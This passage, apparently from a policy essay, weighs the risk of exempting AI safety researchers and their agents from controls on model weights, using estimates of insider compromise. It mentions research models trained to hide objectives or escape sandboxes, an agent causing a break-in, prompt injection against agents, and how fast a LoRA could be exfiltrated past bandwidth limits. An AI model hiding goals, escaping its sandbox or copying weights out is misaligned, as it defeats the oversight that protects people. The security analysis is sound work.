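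The risk an exemption adds depends on how many people already have access. Exempting 20 safety researchers at a company where 200 others can reach the weights raises the yearly chance of a compromise from 63% to 67%. If only 20 others can reach them, the chance rises from under 10% to 18%, more than twice as large an increase. Exemptions therefore add the most risk at the companies that have tried hardest to secure their weights, such as one that had followed the RAND experts who wanted access cut to the low tens. The risk also accumulates over time. If 20 people keep their access for five years, the chance of at least one compromise is 39%.

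The assumed 0.5% may be too low. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows companies' safety practices, criticised Anthropic for leaving insiders who can request access to weight-handling systems outside its ASL-3 standard. It argued that this exclusion probably covers many people, and that many attackers can hack an insider by default. At 2% a year, the chance for 20 people is 33%. The rate may also rise as the list gets shorter, because an attacker can concentrate on fewer targets. If cutting the list from 200 to 20 doubled the risk to each remaining person, the chance would fall from 63% to 18%, a large improvement but smaller than the table shows.

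A compromise doesn't always lead to a theft, and a small group is easier to watch. Suppose security staff know the habits of 20 exempt researchers well enough to stop 80% of attempted thefts. The yearly chance of a successful theft falls from 9.5% to 2%. If they watch 200 people less closely and stop 30% of attempts, the chance is still 50%.

Interpretability researchers are hard to monitor, however, because they constantly write new code and move terabytes of data at irregular times, which can look like theft. A monitor strict enough to catch a thief would often lock them out, bringing back the delay that the exemption was meant to remove. A dedicated cluster avoids most of this problem, because researchers can move data freely inside it and security staff only have to watch the small flow of results that leaves.

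Shlegeris thought a company would gain a lot by moving most research behind an interface, even if 10% of researchers kept direct access. Under the formula, the invented company with 500 capabilities and 50 safety researchers would lower its chance of a compromise from 94% to 24% by cutting direct access from all 550 staff to 55. If 38% of the safety staff worked on interpretability, they would fill 19 of those places, leaving 36 for quantization, serving and the main training run. The company could therefore exempt interpretability researchers without also exempting evaluators, who mostly need only to prompt the model.

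### Deciding who qualifies

Being on a safety team is a poor predictor of needing direct access to model weights. Some quantization engineers need the finished weights more than most evaluators do. Exempting a whole safety department of 50 would give direct access to about 30 people who have little use for it, and would raise the yearly chance of a compromise from 9% to 22%.

Some work also serves both safety and capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes the main objective of Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". A researcher who investigates why a training run went wrong may discover that the model has learned to deceive, or may simply rescue an expensive run, and could use the same tools for both.

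Because of that overlap, a capabilities team with a deadline has a good reason to describe its project as alignment if safety researchers get approvals weekly and everyone else needs one for each experiment. The list can grow without anyone acting dishonestly, because each addition can be reasonable. If a list of 20 grew by a fifth every year, it would reach 50 after five years, and the yearly chance of a compromise would rise from under 10% to 22%.

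A fixed number of places would limit this. To add someone, a manager would have to remove someone else, and so judge whose work needed the weights most. Granting access for a stated task would also help, because a reviewer can check whether a researcher who asked to train probes on a model did only that. Both rules bring back some paperwork. Queue priority is the safest exemption to define loosely, because a capabilities project wrongly given priority delays other teams but gives no one new access to the weights.

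### Models that researchers train to misbehave

Safety teams sometimes create models more dangerous than the ones their company sells. For the auditing experiments, for example, researchers trained models to hide objectives. An exemption for such work loosens access controls on unusually dangerous models.

A model trained to misbehave is perhaps more dangerous if someone inside the company runs it in the wrong place than if someone steals it. A thief could probably fine-tune away an ordinary model's safeguards, so stealing one that already misbehaves would save little work. A model trained to break out of its sandbox should not have the tools and network connections that an ordinary model gets, and nobody should be able to load it by mistake in a product or a training run.

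A researcher can keep the misbehaviour in a LoRA, so that deleting one file removes it, but the file is small and easy to move. A LoRA with 700 million weights takes up about 1.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, and could be copied out in 23 minutes under a limit of one megabyte per second. It does nothing without the model it was trained for, which is good protection if that model is private and its weights stay in the enclave, but no protection if the model is open, since anyone can download it.

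A sensible exemption would therefore let these teams read and change the model freely inside a dedicated cluster, but tighten other rules by requiring them to run it without internet access, label its files, and store them apart from the company's other checkpoints. These precautions hardly slow research on activations, but they do slow research on how models behave with real tools, which the pauses of 2026 also disrupted.

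### AI agents with their team's permissions

The calculations so far include only people, but AI agents now do much of the work. If an agent runs with its user's permissions, an exemption for 20 researchers also covers every agent they start. Suppose each researcher runs ten agents, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance a year of taking control of each agent, a fifth of the rate assumed for a person. The chance of at least one compromise a year among the 20 people and 200 agents is then 26%, compared with 9.5% for the people alone.

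Independence is also a worse assumption for agents than for people. Ten copies of one model share its weaknesses, so instructions hidden in a web page or software package that fool one copy may fool them all. For access to tools and outside systems, Hurel and colleagues give a medium rating to attacks that use such hidden instructions and a high rating to backdoors in the tools, which could give attackers lasting access. An agent may also cause trouble without any attacker, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

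Companies have nonetheless been widening agents' permissions, because this makes the agents more useful. Feedbagel's *How Anthropic contains Claude's expanding access across its products*, a summary of a piece by Anthropic, quotes the company as saying that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that "Today that level of access is routine." Taking down a service is different from copying weights, but the change suggests that a company can quickly get used to granting access it once would have refused.

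A company could limit the exemption to people and make agents use an interface like everyone else's. That would bring exposure back down to the low figure but remove much of the benefit, since a researcher whose agents run most of the experiments gains little from being able to run them by hand. It would probably be better to give agents their own identities inside the dedicated cluster, with narrower permissions. They could read activations and launch analyses there, but could not open outside connections or extend their own access grants. They also could not approve each other's requests, because two copies of the same model should not count as two parties.

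### Whether the trade is worth making

Braun expected strict security to slow safety research more than capabilities research, but still thought the slowdown was justified when a company is building something that could cause extreme harm. Anyone who shares that view has little reason to grant safety teams standing access. They have more reason to support exemptions that add almost no exposure, such as queue priority and small models, and a dedicated cluster if the company can guard it properly.

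Brundage is more worried about the drawbacks of security. AI research depends on conversation and open access, so he writes that extreme measures "could eliminate the very advantage that is purportedly being protected". For example, a company with a lead of a few months could lose it to delays caused by its own controls. He therefore argues against trying to protect everything, but still wants strict protection for weights. He compares them to the private keys behind internet encryption, which organisations manage to guard while billions of people rely on them.

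In his picture of success, the company accepts less convenience in return for more security on its most sensitive models. Weights would leave a data centre only after several people signed off, and the cables would carry only approved kinds of request and response. Exemptions would then depend mainly on the model. Safety staff could work freely on last year's model and under full controls on the newest. They could develop methods on the older model, but the final test of the newest model would fall under the strictest rules, and that test is where they have the least choice about which model to use.

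Wanting to stay ahead of rivals also gives a company no special reason to exempt its safety team. A company with that aim should exempt the engineers who make models train faster and run more cheaply. Exempting safety staff makes sense only to someone who values the results of safety research and doubts that the company would otherwise pay for enough of it.

AI Lab Watch argues that security gives developers time for safety research, because a developer cannot put much effort into safety without being overtaken if a rival can immediately steal an AI system that greatly speeds up AI research. According to the blog, SL3 or SL4 would be very inadequate for such systems. It acknowledges that SL5 would slow development and hurt a company that adopted it alone, so it recommends that companies prepare for SL5 now and coordinate on switching it on.

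An illustrative calculation shows when an exemption would gain more safety work than it puts at risk. Suppose a theft would cost a company a three-month lead, which its 50 safety researchers would have spent on 150 person-months of work. Exempting 20 interpretability researchers adds a 9.5% yearly chance of a compromise, if no one else has access. If every compromise led to a theft, the expected loss would be about 14 person-months a year. The gain depends on how much the controls slow those 20 people:

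| Slowdown without the exemption | Person-months gained per year by exempting 20 people |
|---|---|
| 1.6 (strict controls, no interface) | 90 |
| 1.3 (an interface replaces half of the work with the weights) | 55 |
| 1.15 (a new interface that supports every experiment) | 31 |
| 1.05 (the same interface in later years) | 11 |

With no interface, the exemption gains six times what it risks, and with a mature one it risks slightly more than it gains. If close monitoring cut the chance of theft to 2%, the expected loss would fall to three person-months, and the exemption would gain more than it risks in every row. But the calculation counts only lost research time, not what criminals or a hostile state would do with a stolen model, which is the main reason for guarding weights. It also leaves out experiments that no interface can support. For a company with a good interface, those experiments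 are the best remaining case for direct access, and they may justify a handful of places instead of 20.

A different argument is that securing weights could do harm by encouraging countries to race. If the loser of a race to build very powerful AI can steal the winner's weights, winning brings only a short lead and losing does little harm. Suppose a country expects to lead by 12 months but thinks there is an even chance that its rival will steal the model at once. Its expected lead is six months. If better security cuts that chance to 10%, the expected lead grows to 10.8 months, which gives the country more reason to hurry. Its rival also has more reason to hurry, because it is less likely to be able to steal the model if it loses. This argument is inferred from incentives, without evidence that governments or companies have behaved this way.

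If the racing argument is correct, the added risk of theft from exempting 20 researchers would have a tiny benefit, because it would dampen the race. In the example, raising the chance of theft from 10% to 12% shortens the expected lead from 10.8 months to about 10.6. For this to slow the race, rivals would also have to know about the added risk, and AI Lab Watch points out that companies cannot easily demonstrate how secure they are even when they want to. The argument is more relevant to whether a whole industry should move to SL5 than to who should have access to the weights after it does.
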